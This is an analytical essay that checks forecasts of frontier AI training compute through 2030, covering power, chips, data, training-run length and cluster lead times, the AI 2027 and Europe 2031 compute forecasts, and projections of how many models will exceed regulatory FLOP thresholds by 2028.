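A training run needs power, chips, data and time all at once, so the lowest limit determines its size. A forecaster can weight and average scenarios because they are alternative futures, of which only one will happen, but averaging these limits would imply that plentiful data can make up for missing electricity. The midpoints of the four ranges on a logarithmic scale are 2e29 FLOP for power, 7e29 for chips, 3.5e30 for data and 1.7e31 for communication delay. Their geometric mean is 1.7e30, more than eight times the midpoint for power.

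Epoch AI compared the largest training run that one campus could support with the largest that a network of sites could support, and took the larger because a developer could choose either. The network needs both electricity and enough bandwidth between its sites, so its value is the smaller of those two limits.

Uncertainty makes a large run less likely than the midpoints suggest. If each range is treated as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability of being able to run 2e29 FLOP is about 50% for power, 80% for chips and 82% for data, while communication delay hardly matters. If the limits are independent, the probability that all of them permit the run is only about a third. Epoch AI assumed that fast growth in power and in chip production tend to go together, which raises the combined probability, but not above the 50% for power alone. The odds for power may be better than even,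 since the central estimate of 8 GW is somewhat more than the 6 GW required, but "likely" is still a generous description of the combined probability.

However, the power estimates are deliberately cautious. Epoch AI assumed that suppliers would build no more than utilities and analysts already expected. It calculated that power for a 2030 run would cost about 40% as much as the chips, so a developer who could afford the chips could probably also pay for new power plants. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, but the wait is around five years for a grid connection and ten for a new transmission line.

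Including a limit that a forecast left out can only lower the result. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* examines the time spent moving data within and between chips. With present technology and a maximum training time of three months, runs above 2e28 FLOP become inefficient because moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. This threshold is a tenth of the 2030 trend value and as low as the bottom of the range for the power limit. The 2024 analysis mentions a related problem, the imbalance between memory access and computation, but does not model it. Longer runs and better hardware would raise the threshold, so it isn't a firm ceiling for 2030, but it does leave less technical room for growth than the figures for communication delay imply.

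### From compute to gigawatts

In August 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the power industry, forecast how much power the largest run would draw. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) uses a simple relationship:

growth in power = growth in training compute / (growth in hardware efficiency × growth in training duration)

More efficient chips need less energy for the same work, and a longer run spreads that energy over more days. The table gives each input's range and how much difference it makes over five years.

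| Yearly growth in | Low value | High value | Ratio after five years | Share of log spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.6x | 4.9x | 4.7 | 58% |
| Hardware efficiency | 1.33x | 1.52x | 2.0 | 25% |
| Training duration | 1.10x | 1.20x | 1.5 | 16% |

EPRI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing random values for the three inputs thousands of times and calculating the growth in power each time. The median was 2.6x a year, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2x and 2.9x. From about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025, power would reach about 4 GW after five years at 2.2x, 9.5 GW at 2.6x and 16 GW at 2.9x.

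Training compute accounts for most of the fourfold range in power. If all three inputs took their most extreme values together, power would range from 2.4 to 34 GW, a factor of 14, but independent inputs rarely do that. Treating the input ranges as 90% intervals and combining their logarithmic widths as the square root of the sum of squares gives a factor of 3.9 for the middle 80%, almost exactly the published result. Compute has the widest range and produces about 79% of the variance, compared with 15% for efficiency and 6% for duration.

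The interval for compute measures only the uncertainty in estimating past growth. It leaves out the chance that growth slows, as EPRI acknowledges, even though EPRI expects a slowdown "almost certainly by the 2030s" in the same paper. Compute's interval is therefore the one most clearly too narrow, especially at the low end, and compute is also the input that produces most of the forecast's range.

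The low value for efficiency, 33% a year, is an average of two historical trends. The high value adds a single doubling from 8-bit arithmetic, spread over five years. EPRI points out that developers might use such a gain to train larger models instead of drawing less power. In that case, a high value for efficiency would come with a high value for compute, and their effects on power would partly cancel out.

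The median forecast is for power demand to grow 2.6x a year, faster than the 2.2x a year it has grown since 2018. The difference comes mainly from the length of training runs. EPRI expected runs to lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year, down from 26% to 50%, and assumed that developers would build larger clusters to keep compute growing at the old rate. Epoch AI describes this response as the main reason power demand could exceed its historical trend. If developers instead accept slower growth in compute, power demand might stay on that trend, which reaches about 4 GW in 2030.

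RAND's *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, published in January 2025, projects that a large training run could need 1 GW in a single location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030 if training compute keeps growing as it has. It gives no low or high case, and its single path implies that power needs grow 2.8x a year between those two dates. The 8 GW figure is the midpoint of EPRI's range on a logarithmic scale. The 6 GW estimate from 2024, RAND's 8 GW and EPRI's 9.5 GW are within a factor of 1.6 of each other. Their agreement is weak evidence because all three extrapolate the growth of training compute and would all be wrong if it slowed.

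These figures do not show that enough power will be available. EPRI did not model supply, and the sites that companies had announced by mid-2025 would reach 2 to 5 GW by 2030, enough for only the low end of EPRI's range. A 16 GW run would have to span several sites and would take a large part of the 50 GW or more that EPRI thinks all US AI data centres could need by 2030.

### Training runs cannot keep getting longer

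The nine-month limit on training runs comes from a trade-off between starting early and waiting for better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* expresses this trade-off mathematically. In the simplest version, the value of a run lasting d years is proportional to

d × e^(−g × d)

where g is the combined rate of improvement in chips and algorithms, the sum of the natural logarithms of their yearly growth factors. The first term rewards a longer run, and the second penalises older technology. The product is largest when d = 1/g. With chips improving 1.35x a year and algorithms 3x, g is 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40, so the best run lasts 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. That is also Epoch AI's central estimate, with a confidence interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

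Algorithmic progress affects this limit more than chips do. If algorithms improve 2x a year, the best run lasts about a year, and at 6x it lasts less than six months. Faster algorithmic progress gives developers a reason to shorten their runs, which limits training compute. Forecasters who project effective compute usually omit this connection because they vary compute and algorithms independently.

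The limit also depends on which improvements are counted. A forum copy of *The Longest Training Run* gives 3.55 years with better hardware alone, 1.22 years with better algorithms as well, and 9.12 months with better hardware and rising budgets. It lists 2.52 months for all three together, but this looks like an error, because the growth rates implied by the other figures give about 6.5 months. Epoch AI has since dropped rising budgets from its main estimate, reasoning that a developer can add newly bought chips to a run in progress.

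*Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* compares the theory with actual training runs and disputes two of its assumptions. Known runs of 90 to 180 days rule out the shortest proposed limit, 2.5 months, but are consistent with all the others, including 6.5 months. The author still expects a limit of roughly a year to hold as long as chips and algorithms keep improving at recent rates.

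Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that if training runs stopped lengthening once they reached a year, growth in frontier training compute would fall from 4.8x to 3.2x a year unless developers added chips faster. The 4.8x figure is the growth rate since 2020. The 3.2x figure is how fast compute would have grown if the same hardware had always been used for runs of exactly one year, which leaves out the gains from longer runs. On these trends, runs would reach a year around March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030.

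The interval for that date is too narrow. By construction, the lines meet when the typical frontier run lasts a year. Epoch AI also estimates that date directly from the trend in run durations, and again gets around 2029, but with a 90% interval of 2026 to 2036. The 3.2x estimate is also uncertain, since it is based on 19 models and has an interval of 2.3x to 4.3x.

The limit on training run length affects the 2030 forecast more than the precision of the fitted lines does. If the limit is about nine months, Epoch AI expects runs to reach it in May 2027. Growth would then be lower by a factor of 1.5 a year for about three years, so the largest run in mid-2030 would be around 3.5 times smaller than on the old trend. A one-year limit, reached in March 2029, would make it only 1.7 times smaller. If developers tolerated three-year runs, the slowdown would not begin until 2031. These dates assume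 that durations grow steadily and then stop abruptly, but competition between developers could keep runs short well before then.

Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, but not indefinitely. If the largest run grows faster than the world's stock of computing power, it has to take a larger share of that stock every year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power behind frontier training grows around 2.4x a year, close to the 2.3x growth in the world's stock of Nvidia computing power. The 2.4x fits poorly with the 3.2x in the same analysis. If 2.4x is the better measure of hardware growth, the slowdown would be sharper.

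### Larger clusters take longer to build

The other threat to a constant growth rate is lead time, the period between planning a model and deploying it. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time. Renting chips worth less than $30 million takes almost no time, and buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. Building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. At $300 billion, chip makers would have to build new factories, which takes four to five years.

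Epoch AI expects investors to see how one stage of expansion performs before they pay for the next, because returns on AI are uncertain and a mistake at this scale could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A longer lead time at one stage therefore delays all the later stages. Long lead times would not slow growth if investors ordered several stages at once.

OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and at growth of 2.2x a year it would have $1 trillion worth around 2030. Epoch AI moves that date to about 2035 when it includes longer lead times. The delay is this long, even though $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases, because each stage adds its own wait. Each 2.2x increase is about a third of an order of magnitude and adds about a third of a year to the lead time. Five successive increases therefore come with extra waits of 1/3, 2/3, 1, 4/3 and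 5/3 years, which add up to five years.

A smaller increase in lead time would shorten the delay proportionally. Epoch AI is inconsistent about the size of the effect, as one passage compares four months per tenfold increase with eight months instead of a year. By the same addition, four months would delay the trillion-dollar cluster by about 1.7 years, and eight months by about 3.3 years. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when such a project would normally take up to two years.

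The expected slowdown has not appeared in the data so far. OpenAI's spending on compute was growing 3x a year in late 2026, faster than the 2.2x in the lead-time forecast. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. Training compute could grow at about that rate even if runs stopped getting longer and stayed at one site.

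The lead-time argument applies to a developer's total compute, so Epoch AI thought that training compute could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if developers gave training a larger share. After that, the two constraints would make each other worse, because once runs reach their maximum length, developers can keep up the old rate only by expanding clusters faster, just as each expansion takes longer. Slower growth in training compute would probably slow gains in capability as well.

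### GPT-5 and training compute in 2026

Until GPT-5, OpenAI used more compute for each new GPT model than for the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. EPRI put GPT-4.5 at roughly 2e26 FLOP, although OpenAI published few details. The explanation is that OpenAI focused on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, and applied it to a smaller model.

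GPT-5 broke sharply with OpenAI's earlier trend. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, staying on that trend would have taken about 1e27 FLOP for pretraining (the text-prediction stage) alone. In the article, Josh You of Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI was disappointed with GPT-4.5 because a smaller Anthropic model was better at coding. If so, OpenAI found a better use for its compute rather than running into any of the four limits from 2024.

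GPT-5 weakened the assumption that a leading developer always uses more compute for its next model. The largest run across all developers did not shrink, because xAI's Grok 4 took about 5e26 FLOP that same summer. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. OpenAI's compute spending roughly doubled between mid-2024 and mid-2025, from about $6 billion to $13 billion a year, while the final run of its main model probably shrank.

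In mid-2026, Grok 4 was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI. The 2024 extrapolation gives about 1.6e26 FLOP for mid-2025 and 6.4e26 for mid-2026. Grok 4 therefore used about three times the extrapolated compute when xAI released it, but after a year without a larger known run, the record was no longer above the extrapolation. To reach 2e29 FLOP by mid-2030, the record would have to grow about 4.5x a year from its mid-2026 level.

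The pause in the record is poor evidence of a slowdown, because larger runs may well have taken place without enough public information to measure them. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, also treats continued scaling as the best baseline. It projects runs of about 1e29 FLOP, half the compute of the 2024 extrapolation, on clusters costing more than $100 billion. Reaching 1e29 FLOP would take growth of about 3.8x a year from mid-2026.

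In that report, Epoch AI considers the usual reasons for expecting a slowdown and finds most of them unconvincing. It argues that public text will last until at least 2027, that power is unlikely to be a bottleneck before 2028, and that developers' revenues could justify the investment if they keep growing as they have. It also expects spending on training to rise alongside spending on inference, the running of finished models, because better models make inference more valuable. The financial argument is conditional, since it uses an extrapolation of revenue to support the extrapolation of compute.

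Total compute is a useful second measure because single training runs have become a poor guide to what developers are doing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference combined. It estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute for all three purposes at the end of 2025. The 2024 forecast assumed that a single training run could use 26% of the available chips. If one run instead used 12.5%, which would take all of OpenAI's compute, the median chip limit for 2030 would fall from 9e29 to about 4e29 FLOP. That is still above the trend value of 2e29. OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares are also rising, because both have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

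## The AI 2027 compute forecast: a single path without low or high cases

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) began with the world's total stock of AI chips, worked out how much of it one company would control, and then estimated the size of that company's training runs. Romeo Dean wrote the forecast as a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting nonprofit. In the scenario, AI systems learn to do all coding work early in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of the year. The compute forecast follows a single path, with no low or high case.

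### From chip supply to one company's compute

Dean measures the stock in H100-equivalents and excludes chips less than about a quarter as efficient as an H100. Chip efficiency, meaning computing power per unit of chip area and not per dollar, improves 1.35x a year, a historical trend from Epoch AI. Chip production, measured as the total area of AI chips made, grows 1.65x a year. Multiplied together, these rates make the stock grow 2.23x a year, which Dean rounds to 2.25x. At that rate the stock grows about tenfold, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027.

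Dean checked the efficiency rate against what he knew of Nvidia's plans. He expected the Rubin chip, three years after the H100, to be six times as fast but also 2.4 times as large. Dividing by the increase in size leaves an improvement of 2.5x, or about 1.35x a year. Without that step, the larger chip size would be counted twice, in both efficiency and production.

The third rate is the growth of the leading company's share of the stock, about 1.5x a year. Dean uses OpenAI as his example and projects that its share will rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20% at the end of 2027, as investors pay for more data centres and smaller users' shares shrink.

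| Driver | Growth per year | Growth over three years | Share of log growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip efficiency | 1.35x | 2.5x | 25% |
| Chip production | 1.65x | 4.5x | 42% |
| Leading company's share | 1.5x | 3.4x | 34% |
| Leading company's compute | 3.4x | about 40x | 100% |

### Why packaging and memory set the pace

Dean expects high-bandwidth memory and packaging to limit chip production, as Epoch AI does in its forecast for 2030. He also considers the silicon wafers from which processors are cut. Production can grow only as fast as the scarcest of the three. AI's supply of each grows with total output and with the share that goes to AI chips.

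According to AI 2027's *Research* page, wafer output grows only 1.1x a year, but AI chips can raise their share of it 1.5x a year, so the wafer supply for AI chips again grows 1.65x. Their share has room to grow because in 2023 they used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them. But AI chips already use most of the packaging capacity, and the forecast holds AI's share of memory constant, so supplies of both can grow only as fast as manufacturers expand.

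Manufacturers expanded packaging and memory production about 2.5x between 2023 and 2024. After that, TSMC planned to expand packaging 1.6x a year, and the memory maker SK Hynix projected 1.6x growth in demand. Dean expected both companies to beat those figures and double capacity every year. He then divided by 1.2 because newer packaging and taller stacks of memory are harder to make, which gives roughly 1.65x. Both adjustments are judgement calls, and together they leave the result close to the suppliers' 1.6x figures.

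Later cost data fit the emphasis on memory. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. A memory shortage would raise that share, but so would putting more memory in each chip.

### Status labels instead of low and high cases

Dean labels four of the five sections, including those on chip production and on costs and power, "uncertain but informed". The label for the remaining section, on how a company divides its compute among different uses, is "exploratory and uncertain".

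The AI 2027 compute forecast separately describes its sections on production and distribution as relatively independent of the AI 2027 story, and those on use, research automation, cost and power as far more conditional on it. This distinction matters more than the labels, because the cost and power figures for the leading company have the same label as chip production but would change if AI progressed more slowly than in the story.

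The dependence is clearest in how the company uses its compute. Training runs fall from 40% of the total in 2024 to 20% in late 2027, while research experiments rise from 4% to 35%, because compute for testing ideas becomes the bottleneck once AI systems do most of the research. AI 2027 has two endings, one in which companies race ahead and one in which they slow down, but its table of compute use covers only the race ending.

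The supposedly independent sections also assume parts of the story. AI systems help design chips in 2027, which raises the average chip to 2.4 times the efficiency of an H100 instead of 2.2 times. That adds about 5 million H100-equivalents to the 60 million produced that year, too few to matter much. The distribution forecast depends more heavily on fast progress, since it assumes the leading company will have annualised revenue of $50 billion by the end of 2026.

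The labels rank the sections by confidence but don't indicate how far off a figure might be. If the stock turned out to be 70 million in December 2027, nobody could tell whether that was within the uncertainty Dean had in mind.

The rates Dean considered give a rough range. If packaging and memory capacity grew only 1.6x a year and the new processes were as difficult as he expected, production would grow 1.33x a year and the stock 1.8x. If capacity doubled every year and the new processes caused no difficulties, the stock would grow 2.7x a year. Starting from 10 million in March 2025, the stock would reach about 50 million in the low case and 150 million in the high case by December 2027, a ratio of 3. Using 15% and 20% for the leading company's share widens the ratio for its compute to 4. Nearly 80% of that spread, on a log scale, comes from chip supply, which Dean considered among the best-informed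 parts of the forecast.

### Growth after 2027

Dean expects wafers to become the scarce input after 2027, slowing growth in chip production from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year. If chip efficiency still improves 1.35x a year, growth in the compute stock falls from 2.25x to about 1.7x a year. Over three years, a stock of 100 million H100-equivalents would grow to 490 million at the slower rate, compared with 1.1 billion, or 2.3 times as much, at the original rate.

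This calculation makes the stock slow down too abruptly, because wafer limits affect new chips, not those already installed. Dean forecasts that manufacturers will add 60 million H100-equivalents in 2027. If yearly additions then grow 1.7x and no chips retire, the stock still doubles in 2028 and grows 1.8x in 2030, when it reaches about 670 million. If additions keep growing 2.25x, it reaches 1.2 billion instead. The stock is therefore 1.8 times larger without the wafer limit after three years, and the gap widens after that.

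The timing of the slowdown is also hard to derive from Dean's numbers. TSMC's relevant lines could have produced about 70 million H100-sized chips in 2023, and he expects capacity to grow about 15% a year. The 25 million H100-sized chips he projects for 2027 would use only a fifth of that year's capacity. TSMC could keep shifting wafers from other products to AI chips for several years after that, if its other customers gave them up.

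Growth in the leading company's share will also run out. By Dean's figures, AGI development (work toward artificial general intelligence) at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and in China uses 77% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027, up from less than a quarter three years earlier. After that, these developers can gain little share except from each other. If the leading company's share stopped rising then and the wafer limit took effect, its compute would soon grow less than 2x a year instead of 3.4x. After three years, it would have between a sixth and an eighth of the compute that the 3.4x rate implies. A later study of how many models will exceed regulatory compute thresholds by 2028 reuses the 3.4x rate, although its last year falls in the period for which Dean expected slower growth.

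### The forecast against the record

The most prominent measurement appears to show much faster growth than the forecast. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% interval from 2.7x to 4.1x. At 3.3x a year, Dean's starting point would grow to 267 million H100-equivalents in December 2027, compared with 100 million in the forecast.

But Epoch AI fitted that trend to the number of chips sold each quarter, which measures additions to the stock, and included the surge of 2023. The 2.5x annual growth measured since 2024 is the better comparison for the forecast's 2.23x annual growth in production. Dean's rate is therefore a little low, and the difference compounds to about 40% over three years.

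The forecast of the stock was closer, partly because two errors offset each other. Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates gives 6.9 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to the end of 2024, while Dean put the stock at 8.5 million. He had assumed 2 million from before 2023, which looks high even allowing for gaps in Epoch AI's early data. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the stock then roughly tripled in 2025, while Dean expected it to grow 2.1x.

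| Measure | Dean | Outcome (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold in 2024, H100-equivalents | 5 million | 5.3 million |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million operating |
| OpenAI's compute around the end of 2025 | 1.6 million | 1.7 million |
| Leading company's spending on compute in 2025 | $16 billion | $16 billion |
| Leading company's spending on compute in 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion planned |
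| Largest training run finished by February 2026 | 4e27 FLOP | 5e26 FLOP, largest known |

Going from 20 million chips sold to 100 million in two years requires growth of 2.24x a year, almost exactly the rate in the forecast. The newest data suggest that growth is fast enough, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports in November 2026 that compute capacity grew 2.6x in a year.

The same page reports that agentic inference capacity, the capacity to run AI agents, grew 4.6x. That measure also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Dean described H100-equivalents as a strong proxy for inference compute, but he switched to memory bandwidth to estimate how many AI researchers a company could run. Counting H100-equivalents alone would now miss much of the growth in what the chips can do for users.

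Capital spending provides a separate check on the forecast. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year and expect similar growth in 2026. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the money would buy about 2.2x as much new computing power annually. Dean expected total spending on AI data centres to grow more slowly, by about 50% in both 2025 and 2026, and to reach $1 trillion in 2027. Capital spending on AI was already approaching that level in 2026. Dean's total includes energy, so the two are not quite the same, but buyers seem to be paying more than he expected for a similar number of chips. Rental prices for AI chips also rose by about 30% in 2026, while he expected the cost of an H100-equivalent to fall from $25,000 to $20,000.

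His model of chip production covers only what suppliers can make and assumes that someone will pay for it. That assumption is becoming less safe. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reports that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would need cash reserves or outside money to keep increasing that spending.

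Dean was less accurate about individual companies. He expected xAI to add 1.3 million H100-equivalents to its existing 200,000 in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that xAI ended the year with 600,000 to 700,000. In 2026, xAI rented its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic.

The forecast's clearest miss is the size of the largest training run. The fictional leading company trains a model called Agent-1 from July 2025 to February 2026. The company has 9% of a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents and uses 40% of its share, or about 650,000, for training. Running these for eight months at 30% of peak speed gives 4e27 FLOP, eight times the compute used to train Grok 4.

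The first two inputs were about right, since OpenAI had roughly the compute that Dean expected. The error most likely comes from assigning the whole 40% to one model. A run the size of Grok 4 would have needed only 5% of the company's compute over the same eight months. Dean correctly identified the 40% as a weak point by labelling its section a best guess, but put the training runs that depend on it in a section labelled "informed".

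The forecasters reached a similar verdict in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They graded 15 quantitative predictions by comparing the actual pace of progress with the scenario's. Overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, while compute was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Their best guess was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, although they stressed how little information is public.

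Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so the group averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating the result. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. The group considers compute less central because most of its uncertainty is about what capability a given amount of compute will produce. The 2025 results support that view, since the scenario got compute growth roughly right but was still too fast overall.

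### How the forecast carried over into Europe 2031

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario by Daan Juijn and colleagues about Europe's place in AI, takes its world total largely from the AI Futures Project. Juijn and colleagues measure compute by the electrical power of AI data centres. They report the project's 2025 estimate for 2030 as 435 GW but assume slower growth, reaching about 370 GW in 2031.

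The 435 GW figure is hard to reconcile with the slowdown Dean describes. To reach it from his 62 GW in 2027, power would have to grow 1.9x a year. He assumes that chips become 1.26x more energy-efficient each year, so the stock of compute would have to grow about 2.4x a year, somewhat faster than before the wafer limit.

Europe 2031 does include a slowdown, from about 2.2x a year in 2026 to 1.25x by 2031. The main cause is a shortage of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. As a check, Juijn and colleagues estimate that the world's EUV machines could produce chips drawing 780 to 870 GW between 2026 and 2031 if they made nothing else. Adding 340 GW to the 30 GW that existed at the start of 2026 would take about 40% to 44% of that output. They consider 50% a conservative limit on that share, but AI chips used only a few percent of TSMC's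 advanced lines in 2023.

A preview draft from Europe 2031 attributes the lower total to an unpublished update by the AI Futures Project, so the total is not an independent correction of Dean's forecast. The update put the 2030 figure at 300 GW, and the draft extends that by one year with a logistic curve. According to the draft, the update was expected to appear with a new scenario called AI 2030. In July 2026 the group instead published AI 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group's listed posts from July to early October 2026 include proposals for regulation and an update on coding automation, but no new forecast of world compute.

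Unlike Dean, Europe 2031 has two scenarios, which differ in European policy. In the default scenario, Europe has slightly more than 5% of the world's AI compute in 2031, or almost 21 GW. In the alternative, governments pursue a much more ambitious policy and Europe reaches 15%, or about 56 GW. Both scenarios assume the same world total because chip makers are already producing close to their maximum, so a chip installed in Europe is one that another region doesn't get. Most of Europe's gain of about nine percentage points comes from the United States.

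The ratio between the two scenarios is 2.7, but it depends on the fixed total for world supply because only the alternative is a share of that total. The default comes from a list of existing and announced data centres. If world supply reached only 250 GW, the alternative's 15% share would be 37.5 GW and the ratio would fall to 1.8. At 500 GW, the ratio would rise to 3.6. An error in the world forecast would therefore change how much the European policy seems to achieve.

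## How many models will exceed regulatory compute thresholds by 2028

Some governments use training compute to decide which AI models to regulate. The EU AI Act puts extra requirements on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a class that includes models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. The US AI Diffusion Framework set its threshold for "controlled models" at 1e26 FLOP. According to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, the EU, California and New York now regulate the development of frontier AI models, while the US federal government does not.

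A regulator that sets a compute threshold needs to know how many models will exceed it, and a forecast of the largest training run doesn't give that number. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts it for each year to 2028. By the end of 2028, the paper forecasts 165 models above 1e25 FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 1e26 FLOP (90% interval 45 to 148).

### From total compute to a number of models

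The forecast starts with all the compute used for AI, which grows about 4.1x a year. This rate is a weighted average of 3.4x (weight 0.75) and 6.3x (weight 0.25). The 3.4x is Dean's growth rate for the leading company in the AI 2027 compute forecast. After four years, growth at 6.3x produces about twelve times as much compute as growth at 3.4x. Averaging the two rates before compounding them gives the faster rate less influence than its weight suggests. Compute grows about 290x over four years at the averaged rate, whereas the weighted average of the two four-year outcomes is about 490x.

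A fixed 40% of the compute, falling later to 30%, goes to training models that developers release. Kumar and Manning then divide this training compute among models of different sizes, which takes two more inputs. The largest-model share, s, is the part of a year's training compute that the largest model takes, anywhere from 5% to 50%. The allocation exponent, k, determines how the compute is spread below the largest model. If M is the largest model's training compute, the fraction spent on models smaller than m is

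(m / M)^k

When k is 1, models up to a tenth of the largest model's size together get a tenth of the compute. A lower k gives small models a larger share, so at k = 0.6 the same models get a quarter.

Dividing the compute at each size by the cost of a model of that size gives the number of models. For k = 1, the number released in a year above a threshold C is

models above C = (1/s) × ln(M / C)

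and for lower values of k it is

models above C = (1/s) × k/(1 − k) × ((M / C)^(1 − k) − 1)

A rough calculation with k = 1 comes close to the published medians. It assumes a largest-model share of 16%, the geometric mean of 5% and 50%, and starts from GPT-4, which took about 2.1e25 FLOP to train in 2023. If the largest model's training compute grows 4.1x a year, it reaches 2.4e28 FLOP in 2028. Adding the yearly releases to four models from 2023 gives 161 models above 1e25 FLOP and about 85 above 1e26. The calculation omits the fall in the training share from 40% to 30%, which would reduce the number above 1e25 by at most about seven.

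The formula also explains why the total number of models above 1e25 rises faster than a straight line but more slowly than an exponential, as Kumar and Manning find in their full model. Multiplying compute by 4.1 every year adds the same amount to its logarithm, so each year brings about nine more new models above 1e25 than the year before. The rough calculation has 14 such models released in 2024 and 49 in 2028.

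### Why the largest-model share matters most

In a toy example, Kumar and Manning hold training compute constant and change only the largest model's share of it. A share of 5% gives 224 models, and a share of 50% gives 20. If the total is 100 units of compute, the largest model uses 5 units in the first case and 50 in the second. They set the sizes of all other models relative to the largest, so each model in the first case uses a tenth as much compute as its counterpart in the second, and about ten times as many models fit within the total.

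A fixed legal threshold weakens this effect somewhat because smaller models are cheaper, but more of them fall below the threshold. The table shows the rough calculation with one input changed at a time.

| Input | Values compared | Models above 1e25 FLOP by the end of 2028 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on 6.3x growth | 0.1 and 0.5 | 151 and 177 | 1.2 |
| Growth in compute | 3.4x and 6.3x | 144 and 202 | 1.4 |
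| Exponent k | 1 and 0.6 | 161 and 425 | 2.6 |
| Largest-model share | 50% and 5% | 65 and 386 | 5.9 |

The largest-model share has the largest effect on the count. Its range alone is wide enough to produce the whole published interval, whose ends differ by a factor of 3. Growth in compute, the main driver in most of the earlier forecasts, has little effect here because the count depends on its logarithm.

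The results in the paper's appendices also suggest that the growth rate has a limited effect on the number of models. Raising the weight on the 6.3x rate from 0.1 to 0.5 moves the median from 150 to 195 models. This test is milder than it looks, because it raises the average growth rate only from 3.7x to 4.9x a year, a threefold difference in compute after four years. But even a full switch from 3.4x to 6.3x raises the rough total by only 40%.

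The exponent k could introduce a larger error. Kumar and Manning report that sampling k from the range 0.5 to 0.7 raises the median to 359 models, well above the top of their published interval. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain, but the direction is right. Allocating more compute to smaller models puts many more of them over the threshold, since by 2028 a model can use a thousandth of the largest model's training compute and still exceed 1e25 FLOP.

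### One company's growth rate for the whole world

Dean's 3.4x includes growth in the leading company's share of the world's chips. Kumar and Manning apply it to all AI workloads, but a gain in one company's share doesn't increase the world total. Dean's rate for the world's stock of chips was 2.25x, and using it in the weighted average lowers growth from 4.1x to about 3.3x.

The correction cuts compute in 2028 by about two-thirds, but the number of models above 1e25 FLOP falls only from roughly 161 to 140, and the number above 1e26 from about 85 to 65. The 1e26 count falls proportionally more because that threshold is closer to the largest model's compute, so the same cut removes a larger share of the gap between them.

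The 3.4x is partly defensible. Only a few developers train models this large, and Dean expected their combined share of the world's compute to more than triple in three years, to 77%. Together with growth in the total stock of compute, that implies about 3.3x a year for the group. But after 2027 the group's share could grow by at most another 30%, from 77% to 100%, so this reasoning doesn't support the 3.4x for 2028. A direct measure would be better, such as Epoch AI's newer estimates of the compute that five leading developers use.

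### The share that goes to training

The fixed training share is also doubtful. OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its 2024 R&D compute budget on final training runs, and a smaller share of its total compute budget, which also covered serving customers. If developers used 10% of their compute for final training runs instead of 40%, the rough total of models above 1e25 FLOP would fall to about 118.

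Kumar and Manning also tried a much higher share, about 90% in 2024, taken from GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation. The effect on the total depends heavily on how developers use the extra compute. If the largest model grows in proportion, the rough total rises only to 187. If the largest model stays the same size, developers can train 2.25 times as many models and the total reaches about 358.

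The published tables don't resolve this, because the table for a lower k is identical to the one for a larger training share. Both give a 2024 median of 46 models, twice the figure in the main forecast. A larger training share could explain such an early jump, but a lower k could not, since even the largest models in 2024 were only a few times above 1e25 FLOP. The 359 reported for a lower k may therefore be the result for the larger training share. Kumar and Manning had posted no corrected version by January 2026, so neither table is safe to rely on.

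### What past years can test

Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, but the test has little power because they had only about six yearly data points for estimating how developers divide compute among models. Holding out the four test years would leave about two for the estimate, while using all six would mean testing the estimate on the same data that produced it. Neither approach can show whether the largest model's share of compute drifts over a decade.

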